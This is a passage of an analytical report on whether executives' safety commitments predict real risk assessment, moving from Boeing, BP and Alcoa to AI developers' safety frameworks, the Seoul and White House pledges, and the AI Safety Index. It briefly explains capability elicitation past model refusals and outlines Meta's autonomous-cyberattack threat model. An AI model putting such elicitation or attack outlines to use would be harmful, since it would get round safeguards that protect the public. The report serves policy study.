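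Another employee who flew one of the sessions reacted more quickly and wrote that the question needed more analysis. In 2016 one of Boeing's engineers asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly, and another employee questioned the use of a single sensor. Employees had therefore identified both weaknesses, but Boeing didn't correct its assessment.

The verdict on the furniture retailer's chatbot in the earlier example depended on a guess about how many customers would act on a wrong answer. Boeing's assessment similarly depended on an assumption about how quickly pilots would react. A survey that records only whether a company assesses risk would count Boeing as a "yes". So even a strong association between endorsement and assessment wouldn't show that endorsing companies assess their risks well.

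### Alcoa under Paul O'Neill

Paul O'Neill, who became chief executive of the aluminium producer Alcoa in 1987, is the best-known example of a leader whose commitment changed routine practice. He told investors that worker safety would be his priority and that he wanted no injuries. According to Charles Duhigg's *The Power of Habit* (2012), the most widely read account, O'Neill required the president of a business unit to report any worker's injury to him within 24 hours, with a plan to prevent it from happening again.

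Under the rule, each unit president had to produce a document by a deadline. To meet it, presidents needed to hear about injuries quickly from their managers, who needed to hear from supervisors on the factory floor. Someone also had to find out what had caused the injury in order to explain how to prevent a repeat. BP's goal of "no accidents" was much like O'Neill's, but BP had no comparable rule that sent an overdue hazard study to the chief executive.

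Accounts of O'Neill's tenure usually say that Alcoa's rate of lost workdays from injury fell from 1.86 to 0.2 per 100 workers by 2000. Injury rates across American industry fell much less in the same period, so the rule may well have helped. But these figures don't show how many of Alcoa's plants listed their hazards, estimated them or compared them with a limit.

They are also the same type of figure that misled BP. O'Neill's rule applied after someone had been hurt, so it was best suited to accidents that happen often enough to learn from. The risk of a tower exploding would not trigger the rule until an explosion hurt someone. BP might have reduced falls further by adopting the rule at Texas City and still not have completed the relief valve study. A similar rule for rare hazards would need a different trigger, such as a missed deadline for a hazard study or an instrument reading outside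 its range.

### What chosen cases can and can't establish

The Texas City accident shows that a leader's commitment to safety does not guarantee a proper risk assessment. The commitment there did not lead to a proper assessment of a specific hazard because executives watched the injury rate, staff filled in forms without doing the analysis, and budget cuts delayed a study that engineers needed. An auditor can look for each of these problems at another company before an accident.

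But accident reports can't show whether endorsement predicts assessment. Suppose 90% of 100,000 companies have leaders who endorse safety, and 60% of those companies have assessed their worst hazard, compared with 20% of the others. Suppose also that a disaster strikes 1 in 100 companies that haven't assessed the hazard and 1 in 1,000 that have.

| | Companies | Disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Leader endorses, hazard assessed | 54,000 | 54 |
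| Leader endorses, hazard not assessed | 36,000 | 360 |
| Leader doesn't endorse, hazard assessed | 2,000 | 2 |
| Leader doesn't endorse, hazard not assessed | 8,000 | 80 |

Companies whose leaders endorsed safety assess the hazard three times as often as other companies. Even so, 360 of the 496 disasters (73%) happen at companies whose leader endorsed safety but which hadn't assessed the hazard, so someone who reads only the accident reports may well conclude that endorsement is worthless.

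If endorsement made no difference and 60% of both groups assessed the hazard, the share would be almost the same, at 78%. So disasters like Texas City would be common whether or not endorsement predicted assessment. To tell which is the case, researchers need data on the companies that had no disaster. The same problem will arise with the AI incidents of 2026.

Success stories have the opposite bias. People write about O'Neill because Alcoa's injury rate fell. Other chief executives may have imposed similar rules with little effect, and few people would have had reason to write about them.

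Investigators also work backwards from a known hazard. After the explosion, it was easy to see that the refinery's list of 80 major risks should have included the drum, but beforehand the drum was one of many possible omissions. Other refineries probably have similar gaps in their lists that no one will ever notice. *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, Rusch's summary of the National Commission's conclusions, includes the claim that the failures at Macondo "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry". The involvement of three large companies gives that doubt some support, but one blowout can't show how many other wells had the same problems.

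The Baker Panel's study is more informative because it included four refineries besides Texas City. In 2006 the panel asked staff whether their refinery's management gave process safety a high priority "through actions and not just empty slogans". The table gives the share who disagreed or tended to disagree.

| | Carson | Cherry Point | Texas City | Toledo | Whiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 17% | 12% | 29% | 54% | 16% |
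| Operations managers | 0% | 5% | 6% | 12% | 4% |
| Number of plant managers since 1997 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

All five refineries had the same chief executive and the same official goal, yet their operators had very different opinions of management. At every refinery, managers were more positive than operators, which is another reason to doubt surveys that ask only managers about commitment. The most negative answers came from Toledo, which had not had an explosion comparable to the one at Texas City. Answers at Texas City may have been more negative before the accident, since its management had begun to make changes by the time of the survey.

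In 2022, a fire at the Toledo refinery killed two workers, and the CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects that accident with Texas City. One fire 16 years after a survey is weak evidence that workers' opinions predict accidents. A better test would survey workers at many sites, including sites that had no accidents, and check each site's hazard studies at the same time.

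## How specific are AI developers' written commitments to assess risk?

Most AI developers' written commitments are vague about which risks the developers will look for and how much risk they will accept. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve published frontier safety frameworks, and the median score for risk identification was 16%. Companies that use stronger safety language in their frameworks score slightly higher on average, but with so few companies the difference could easily be due to chance. Several developers have also loosened their commitments since 2025.

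### What company leaders have signed

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement identifies one possible harm, extinction, but not how AI could cause it. It does not commit the signatories to any action, including assessing their models.

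The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, which the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024, are much more demanding. The signatories promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. By the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each company was to publish a framework explaining how it would do this.

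A company that kept all of these promises would identify its risks, analyse them and compare them with a threshold, which are the steps of a risk assessment. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company with a vague threshold can claim to have kept its promise.

The most recent pledge is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists six company signatories: the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. President Trump also signed it and called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

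The accord is one page long, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
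- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all of this.

The first layer comes closest to risk assessment, since monitoring can show that a model has become able to help with a cyberattack. But none of the four layers requires a company to estimate how likely or severe a harm is, or to set a limit beyond which a monitoring result is unacceptable. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) includes "risk reviews" in its summary of the companies' commitments, but in the text that The Tribune quotes, the outside assessments cover only whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

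An auditor can confirm that every control works without noticing that the company has overlooked a risk, as BP overlooked the risk of overfilling a tower at its Texas City refinery.

The signatories could still make the accord more specific. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, they haven't agreed on a common auditor or a single testing method, but they will meet regularly to develop standards.

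### Who published the framework promised at Seoul

By early 2026, twelve signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a framework and at least six had not.

| Published a framework | Signed but had not published one |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

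These lists come from Stelling and colleagues, who leave out IBM and Samsung Electronics, although both companies signed. If neither has published a framework, twelve of the twenty signatories (60%) have kept this promise. Outsiders could easily check it, and it had a deadline, so one might expect companies to have kept it more often than their promises about internal work.

Stelling and colleagues also mention two well-known developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, that neither signed nor published a framework. Signing therefore seems to go with publishing, as expected, since companies that sign commit to publishing a framework. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks in 2023, before they signed, so they were partly endorsing something they already did.

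Some frameworks have changed since they first appeared. Anthropic published an additional document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 and replaced its main policy two months later. California law now requires the largest developers to publish a framework.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework on 65 criteria in four areas: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Each area counts for a quarter of the overall score.

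A framework gets 0% on a criterion that the company doesn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information and 50% for a moderately detailed approach with important gaps. Higher scores, up to 100%, require more detail. A company scores lower for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it "will". Two researchers split the areas between them for the first scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

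A company's score for risk identification depends 40% on its coverage of known risks, 20% on its search for unknown risks, and 40% on its risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to harm. OpenAI scored 63%, 0% and 18% on these parts, for a weighted total of 32%, the highest of any company.

Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because SaferAI based its criteria on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. SaferAI calls the criteria aspirational.

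The companies could improve their frameworks by adopting each other's practices. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score 54% overall and 47% for risk identification, both about three times the median. It would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may lack good methods for risk analysis and evaluation, whereas in governance most companies haven't adopted practices that others have.

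The scores cover only documents, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score. SaferAI also gives credit for having a process even if the process is poor, so a company could earn points for a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they treated G42 leniently.

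### A concrete passage and a vague one

Meta's framework contains some of the most specific descriptions of risk. One outcome Meta wants to prevent is a model that can break into a well-protected company's network from start to finish without human help. The network in this scenario has all its security updates and requires more than a password to log in.

In the attack Meta describes, the model would get into the network, find sensitive data, gain higher access rights, move between machines, and hold the company to ransom or steal its trade secrets. It would do so quickly, or for much less than such an attack costs on the black market. Meta says the ability to reliably solve complex hacking challenges at a professional level would make this possible.

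Meta's commitment is specific enough for outsiders to dispute. A security expert might say that it leaves out a step in the attack, or that hacking challenges are a poor substitute for real networks. Meta's staff can also test whether a model solves the challenges. But Meta doesn't estimate how likely such an attack is, and "much less" than the black-market price could mean half of it or a hundredth. Meta scored 41% for risk modelling, the highest of the twelve developers.

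Google DeepMind sets capability levels at which a model poses "heightened risk of severe harm", but it doesn't define "heightened" or "severe". Two of its employees could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a model poses such a risk. For misalignment, the company calls its levels exploratory and doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk.

Google DeepMind's framework covers a wider range of risks than any other, including cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research. It scored 43% for its coverage of known risks, against 18% for Meta. But the number of risks a company lists doesn't determine how well it describes each one.

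xAI also goes into detail on one subject. It sets out five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and SaferAI considers this the best published example of its kind.

### Limits without probabilities

The retailer could judge its chatbot's risk because it had decided in advance to accept no more than five customers a month losing a refund through wrong answers. None of the twelve developers has published a comparable limit, one that specifies both the severity of a harm and its maximum acceptable frequency or probability.

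Some developers have defined how severe a harm they want to avoid, but not how likely it would have to be to stop a release. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse is lower, at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. A reader can't tell from these figures whether OpenAI would release a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing such a disaster, or only one with a chance below one in a million.

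The same problem affects the thresholds meant to show when a model has become dangerous. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on them. Many use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (significant help to someone trying to cause harm) without saying how much help is meaningful. No company has published a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous answers.

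ISO accepts risk assessments that use descriptive grades instead of exact probabilities. Cohere uses such grades, rating the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high. It scored 75% for prioritizing the most severe and probable risks, more than any other company. Nvidia's formula multiplies likelihood, severity and observability. But neither company connects its ratings to a step-by-step account of how the harm would occur, and both score below the median for risk identification overall.

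### Risks that nobody has listed

The weakest part of the frameworks is the search for risks the companies don't already know about. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on it. Amazon, G42 and Nvidia scored 7% to 10% for mentioning that testing might reveal new or emerging risks, but they describe no process designed to find them.

Most companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, usually including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They rarely explain why they leave others out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for their explanations. Cohere says it excludes radiological and nuclear risks and AI systems that copy themselves because the studies of these risks are too immature. This reasoning is debatable, particularly since poor evidence about a severe risk might justify studying it more.

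An early version of OpenAI's framework included a dedicated workstream for finding new kinds of risk, and OpenAI acknowledged in it that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". SaferAI scored a later version and gave OpenAI 0% for finding new kinds of risk. So the gap can't be explained entirely by nobody having thought of such a process.

Meta holds workshops and threat-modelling exercises with experts, and says in its framework that it will design new tests for any new threat they identify. The framework scored 75% for its plans to add new risks to Meta's assessments after release. But Meta would add them this way only when a model can carry out an entire threat scenario, so it could miss a model that helps with most of the steps.

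### Whether stronger safety language goes with better risk identification

SaferAI's scores allow a direct test of whether endorsement is associated with assessment in companies' written frameworks. One of the 65 criteria, "tone from the top", measures how clearly the company commits itself to reducing risk in its framework. The table compares scores on this criterion with those for assessing risk and for having a senior executive responsible for risk.

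| Company | Tone from the top | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Executive risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 26% | 21% | 75% |
| xAI | 50% | 22% | 21% | 0% |
| G42 | 50% | 17% | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 50% | 11% | 16% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 32% | 28% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 25% | 14% | 11% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 12% | 14% | 0% |
| Naver | 25% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Meta | 10% | 23% | 27% | 0% |
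| Google DeepMind | 10% | 22% | 21% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 7% | 13% | 25% |
| Cohere | 10% | 7% | 5% | 25% |

The four companies with the strongest tone average 19% for risk identification, the middle four 16% and the bottom four 15%. The rank correlation between tone and risk identification is about 0.24, with tied companies given the average of their ranks. The correlation between tone and risk analysis and evaluation is 0.18.

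These positive relations are weak and may be due to chance. If tone and risk identification were unrelated, a sample of twelve companies would show a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.24 nearly half the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.7, which includes both a moderate negative relation and a strong positive one.

The result also depends heavily on individual companies. Without Microsoft and Cohere, the correlation is about −0.11. Among the seven companies that SaferAI doesn't count as leaders in model capability, those with a stronger tone score higher on risk identification on average. The average is 14% for the two with the strongest tone, 11% for the next three and 7% for the two with the weakest tone. The five leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) show no such pattern, and OpenAI scores highest with a middling tone. Groups this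 small can show a pattern by chance.

A flaw in the measure of tone probably makes the correlation look stronger than it is. xAI earned its 50% partly for the sentence "xAI seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models", which is hardly more specific than "We take AI safety seriously". But it also got credit for warning about particular dangers, such as weapons and loss of control over AI. Meta lost points because its general statements didn't mention specific risks. If naming risks raises a company's tone score, the correlation partly compares risk identification with itself, as often happens in research on workplace safety.

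Different raters might also have reached different results. AI Lab Watch, another project that rates developers, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% overall, while SaferAI gives them 20% and 21%. The two projects measure somewhat different things, because AI Lab Watch considers evidence beyond the frameworks. SaferAI's raters also knew which company they were scoring, so their general opinion of it could have influenced several of its scores at once.

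In these frameworks, companies with any credit for an executive risk officer don't score higher for risk identification, even though having one takes more commitment than using strong language. These four companies average 14% for risk identification, compared with 18% for the other eight, and the rank correlation is −0.11. However, only Anthropic documents the role in detail, and it has the second-highest score for risk identification. The other three get 25% on the officer criterion for mentioning something similar, which may mean little in practice.

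Signing the White House accord has the clearest relation to risk identification scores. The six companies whose executives signed average 23%, and the other six average 10%. Nvidia is the only signatory that scores below any company that didn't sign. But the frameworks came before the accord, so it can't have caused the difference. The signatories include all five leaders in model capability, which have had more reason to study severe risks and were also the obvious companies to invite. The companies that didn't sign include Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. The signature helps predict which developers have better frameworks, but a list of the leading developers would predict this about as well.

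Microsoft's case illustrates that how well signing predicts a company's score depends on which score is used. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft's framework scores lower on risk identification than those of all six signatories' companies, but higher on governance than four of them.

All twelve of these companies had also signed the Seoul commitments and then published a framework. The data exclude companies that ignored the subject. Including them could strengthen the association considerably, because they would score zero on both measures.

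### How xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks

Companies can rewrite these frameworks at any time, so a commitment may not last until it is needed. Two companies published new versions during SaferAI's study, and both versions were less specific in several places than the ones they replaced.

xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a final version in August. In the draft, it committed itself to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the final version, it says only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" of certain dangers with a statement that it may do so.

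The draft included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but xAI removed them from the final version. In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. There may have been good technical reasons to drop the thresholds, but critics of voluntary commitments worry that developers will remove published limits after their models exceed them, as happened here.

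Google DeepMind made similar changes in the third version of its framework, published in September 2025.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Updating the safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
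| Oversight | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| Comparison with competitors | Not a factor | A small increase in risk relative to competitors can justify deployment |

The change in the first row removed the only number an outsider could have used to say that a model had crossed the threshold. In the same revision, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the framework's list of risks but defined some risks less precisely.

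Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can improve its internal practice while simplifying its public documents, and that some of the original commitments may have been badly designed. Neither company published a list of its changes and the reasons for them, which would have helped readers tell improvements from backsliding.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic made a more fundamental change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy came into effect. Version 2.2, which SaferAI had scored, committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 removed the promise to pause regardless of what others did. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid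 slowing development*, 2026). SaferAI's scores for Anthropic therefore describe a policy no longer in force.

Unlike the other two companies, Anthropic explained its decision at length. It argued, among other things, that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, a point Stelling and colleagues attribute to Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky. If a finding of high risk would automatically stop a company's most important project, the assessors would be under pressure to avoid that finding. They might choose an easier test or interpret an ambiguous result favourably. Without the automatic penalty, they could be more candid. Rewards attached to a safety measure can also affect the work behind it, as BP found with its bonuses, although the trouble there seems to have come from removing the reward.

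Anthropic's other main argument is that if one careful developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the world may gain little safety and lose the careful developer's influence. Version 2.2 already partly allowed for this. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its required safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, and it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when its competitors have weaker safeguards.

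The main objection to such exceptions is that they can lower standards at every company. If each company judges its risk by comparison with the others, then when one becomes less careful, the rest have a reason to do the same, even if none of them believes the resulting level of risk is acceptable. Meta's framework has a comparable clause. Its threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely" make a threat possible, so Meta's model would fall below the threshold if a competitor had an equally dangerous one.

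Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports a similar criticism from the outside experts who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, which they called "moving the goalposts". The institute has long campaigned for strong action against AI risk, and several of the experts share its concerns, so they were unlikely to be lenient. But three of the four companies that SaferAI scored highest for their policies on halting development (Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) were among those the experts said had weakened or dropped their commitments.

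A pause is a way of treating a risk, so a company can drop its promise to pause and still assess risks carefully. Anthropic still promises to assess risks, and it built version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy partly around publishing what it calls Risk Reports. But it has weakened its commitment to act on a bad result. If a company decides in advance what it will do when a risk exceeds its limit, staff and outsiders can hold it to that decision. Without such a decision, its leaders are free to go ahead even when an assessment finds that the risk is over the limit.

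Leaders already had much of this freedom under the older frameworks. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risks that remain after safeguards. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Depending on how much they care about safety, executives could use this discretion to stop a release that the written thresholds would allow or to approve one despite a worrying assessment.

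The White House accord would limit this discretion slightly, since each signatory's company is to have an independent board committee and an outside auditor. That goes further than most of their frameworks. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all scored 0% for having a board committee that oversees decisions about risk, and none scored above 10% for involving external auditors. If these four companies keep to the accord, more people will check their controls, but the companies will still decide for themselves which risks to look for and how much risk is too much.

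## Do AI developers carry out the assessments they promise?

Some AI developers carry out the assessments they promise, in part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders say they would support a pause in AI development under some conditions, publish far more evidence of testing their models for dangerous capabilities than most competitors, but outside experts graded their risk assessment only C+. The main exception to the apparent link between endorsement and assessment is xAI, which got a D- although its founder, Elon Musk, has backed AI safety legislation. Companies that publish little get low grades whatever they do in private, so part of that link may be between endorsement and openness instead.

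### Promises to the White House

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The first commitment was to red-team their models with both their own staff and independent experts. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gives a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had satisfied by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%.

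These totals are a poor guide to risk assessment because they also cover subjects such as watermarks and education programmes. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many only because they don't make models that produce audio or images. The average score on the three red-teaming indicators was 35%.

| Red-teaming indicator | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming by the company's own staff | 7 of 16 |
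| Red-teaming by outsiders | 8 of 16 |
| Red-teaming that covers every risk listed in the commitment | 2 of 16 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |

The listed risks include help with weapons and cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and bias. Six companies (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce) got no points for red-teaming. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations.

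A company that scored zero may still have done some testing, because the researchers gave no credit for leaks, press reports or private work. The scores also depend on how the rubric divides the subject. IBM, for instance, got a point for reporting on adversarial testing but none for red-teaming. Two researchers independently scored every company and at first agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, so small differences between companies don't mean much.

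Since all sixteen companies signed, the study can't show whether signing predicts testing. Among the signatories, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum earned 67% of the available points for red-teaming, and the other ten earned 17%. Joining a body that works on safety takes more effort than signing a pledge, so this fits the idea that more demanding endorsements are better predictors. But the members also build the most capable models, while some of the other signatories hardly develop models at all and have less to test.

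The first seven companies to sign the commitments averaged 69% overall, and the next eight averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments matched what those companies were already doing. However, Inflection, one of the first seven, scored zero for red-teaming.

### How the AI Safety Index grades risk assessment

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives more recent evidence and includes companies that never signed the White House commitments. For this July edition, seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The area called risk assessment covers what companies have done to test their current flagship models, and excludes what they have promised to do. It has six indicators:

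- dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with things like biological weapons or cyberattacks
- elicitation, meaning how hard the testers try to bring out everything the model can do
- human uplift trials, which are experiments comparing how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help
- independent review, in which outside experts check the developer's own evaluations
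- testing by outsiders before release
- bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find safety problems.

Elicitation matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfill it. Someone who gets past the refusal could use an ability the test never revealed. To avoid this, developers test versions of the model trained not to refuse, and give them tools and more time to reason.

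The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. Not all of them graded every area. The institute published only the average grades, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

Even the best companies' assessments had large gaps. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model the index examined. Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and an outside laboratory had run one that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Almost no company got a truly independent review of its evaluations, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of the outsiders who tested their models. One expert complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test for.

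Outside scrutiny has increased since the institute collected its evidence. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. OpenAI has also agreed to some form of evaluators embedded in the company, according to thezvi's weekly newsletter *AI #197*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The next edition of the index may therefore show more independent review, though the government pushed for both the limited release of GPT-5.6 and the hiring of auditors.

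### What leaders have said and how their companies scored

The table compares each company's risk-assessment grade with its leaders' position on extreme risk, as the Future of Life Institute and its experts describe it.

| Company | Leaders' position on extreme risk | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorses having the option to slow or pause frontier development | C+ |
| OpenAI | Endorses the same option and calls for global institutions that could slow development | C+ |
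| Google DeepMind | Chief executive Demis Hassabis says he would support a pause | C+ |
| Meta | Has begun to engage with frontier risks since a change of leadership | D+ |
| xAI | Elon Musk personally supported SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, but the company is largely silent on policy | D- |
| Z.ai | Little sign of engagement; defers to government guidance | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Little sign of engagement; defers to government guidance | F |
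| DeepSeek | Little sign of engagement; defers to government guidance | F |
| Mistral | Consistently plays down the risk | F |

Eight of the nine companies fit the expected pattern. The three whose leaders would support a pause share the highest grade, Meta comes next, and the four that say little about extreme risk or play it down all fail. Musk's public position would put xAI near the top, but its grade is closer to the bottom.

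If we count Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as the companies whose leaders endorse strong action, their grades average 1.9 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other five companies (C+ = 2.3, D+ = 1.3, D- = 0.7, F = 0). Only two of the 126 ways to pick four of the nine companies give an average at least that high. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but we chose the groups after seeing the grades, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

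Geography explains most of the pattern just as well as endorsement does. All five companies that passed are American or, like Google DeepMind, American-owned, and the four that failed are Chinese or French. Among the five, Meta is the only one whose leaders haven't taken a strong position, and its grade falls between those of xAI and the other three. We therefore can't tell from the index whether endorsement predicts assessment among companies from the same country. American developers have many things in common besides their leaders' opinions, including more capable models, questions from the same journalists and a habit of publishing system cards.

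Publishing a written framework matched the risk assessment results more closely than signing the Seoul commitments did. The five companies that published a framework are the five that passed. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the commitments without publishing a framework, and they failed along with DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did neither. But publishing a framework also divides the American companies from the rest, so this isn't independent evidence that more demanding endorsements are better predictors.

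The quality of a developer's framework seems to predict actual risk assessment less well than whether the developer has a framework at all. SaferAI gave xAI and Google DeepMind the same score for the risk identification in their frameworks, but the two companies' grades for actual assessment differ widely.

Changes over time give mixed evidence on whether leaders' attitudes matter. Meta has risen from sixth to fourth place overall since the previous edition. After a reshuffle at the top of the company, it carried out more internal and external evaluations and the experts noticed its leaders taking the risks of advanced AI more seriously, which is consistent with attitudes mattering. xAI fell from fourth to seventh without any reported change in Musk's views. However, a company's overall rank can rise or fall because its competitors changed.

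### Why xAI doesn't fit

The experts found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessments. The company published no tests of whether Grok 4.1, the model in the index, could speed up AI research, and it made only weak efforts to bring out the model's full abilities. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI has a substantial safety team, and no procedure that links a breach of the company's thresholds to a release decision.

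The institute describes a gap between what Musk says and what his company does. His support for SB 1047 may well have been sincere. But a leader can support a law that would make every developer assess its risks while his own company, not yet required to do so, does little. He may even think such assessments are worthwhile only if the law requires them, because a company that tests alone falls behind its competitors.

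The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind support a pause only under conditions that let them commit to little now. A pause would begin only if several well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had stopped. No company has offered to go first. As signals of commitment, these statements demand hardly more of the speaker than Musk's, so how much they demand doesn't explain why the three companies test more than xAI.

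xAI also stopped answering the institute's survey, which it had done for earlier editions. That may have lowered its grade, since the survey lets companies report practices they haven't published elsewhere. But a company can publish its tests without answering a survey, and the large gaps in xAI's own model card don't depend on the survey.

### Whether commitments are an "unreliable proxy"

The Future of Life Institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It bases this on finding that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. OpenAI, for example, opposed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and has links to a political fund that experts criticised.

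This evidence is mostly about lobbying. A company can oppose a safety law and still test its models carefully, and two of the three companies named got the highest grade for risk assessment. Across the nine companies, leaders' statements predict the ranking on risk assessment fairly well, except for xAI, but they are a worse guide to how high the grades are. Three chief executives have discussed pausing AI for the sake of humanity, yet none of their companies earned more than a C+ for risk assessment, which is probably lower than most people would expect from those statements.

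One objection to the index is that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, chose the experts. One of them, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, started the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In comments published with the index, he calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The choice of experts could explain why no grade is higher than C+, but it is less obvious why it would change the companies' ranking.

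A more serious problem for measuring the association is that the institute gave every expert the evidence for all six areas, including a section on how openly leaders discuss extreme risks. An expert who admired a leader's frankness might have graded that company's tests more generously, which would make endorsement look like a better predictor than it is. xAI received a D- despite Musk's warnings, which suggests that the effect was not overwhelming. The institute could remove this problem by having different experts grade the tests and the statements.

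The overall grades would be even less suitable for this comparison because they partly measure endorsement itself. Their information sharing section gives credit for publicly acknowledging catastrophic risk and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

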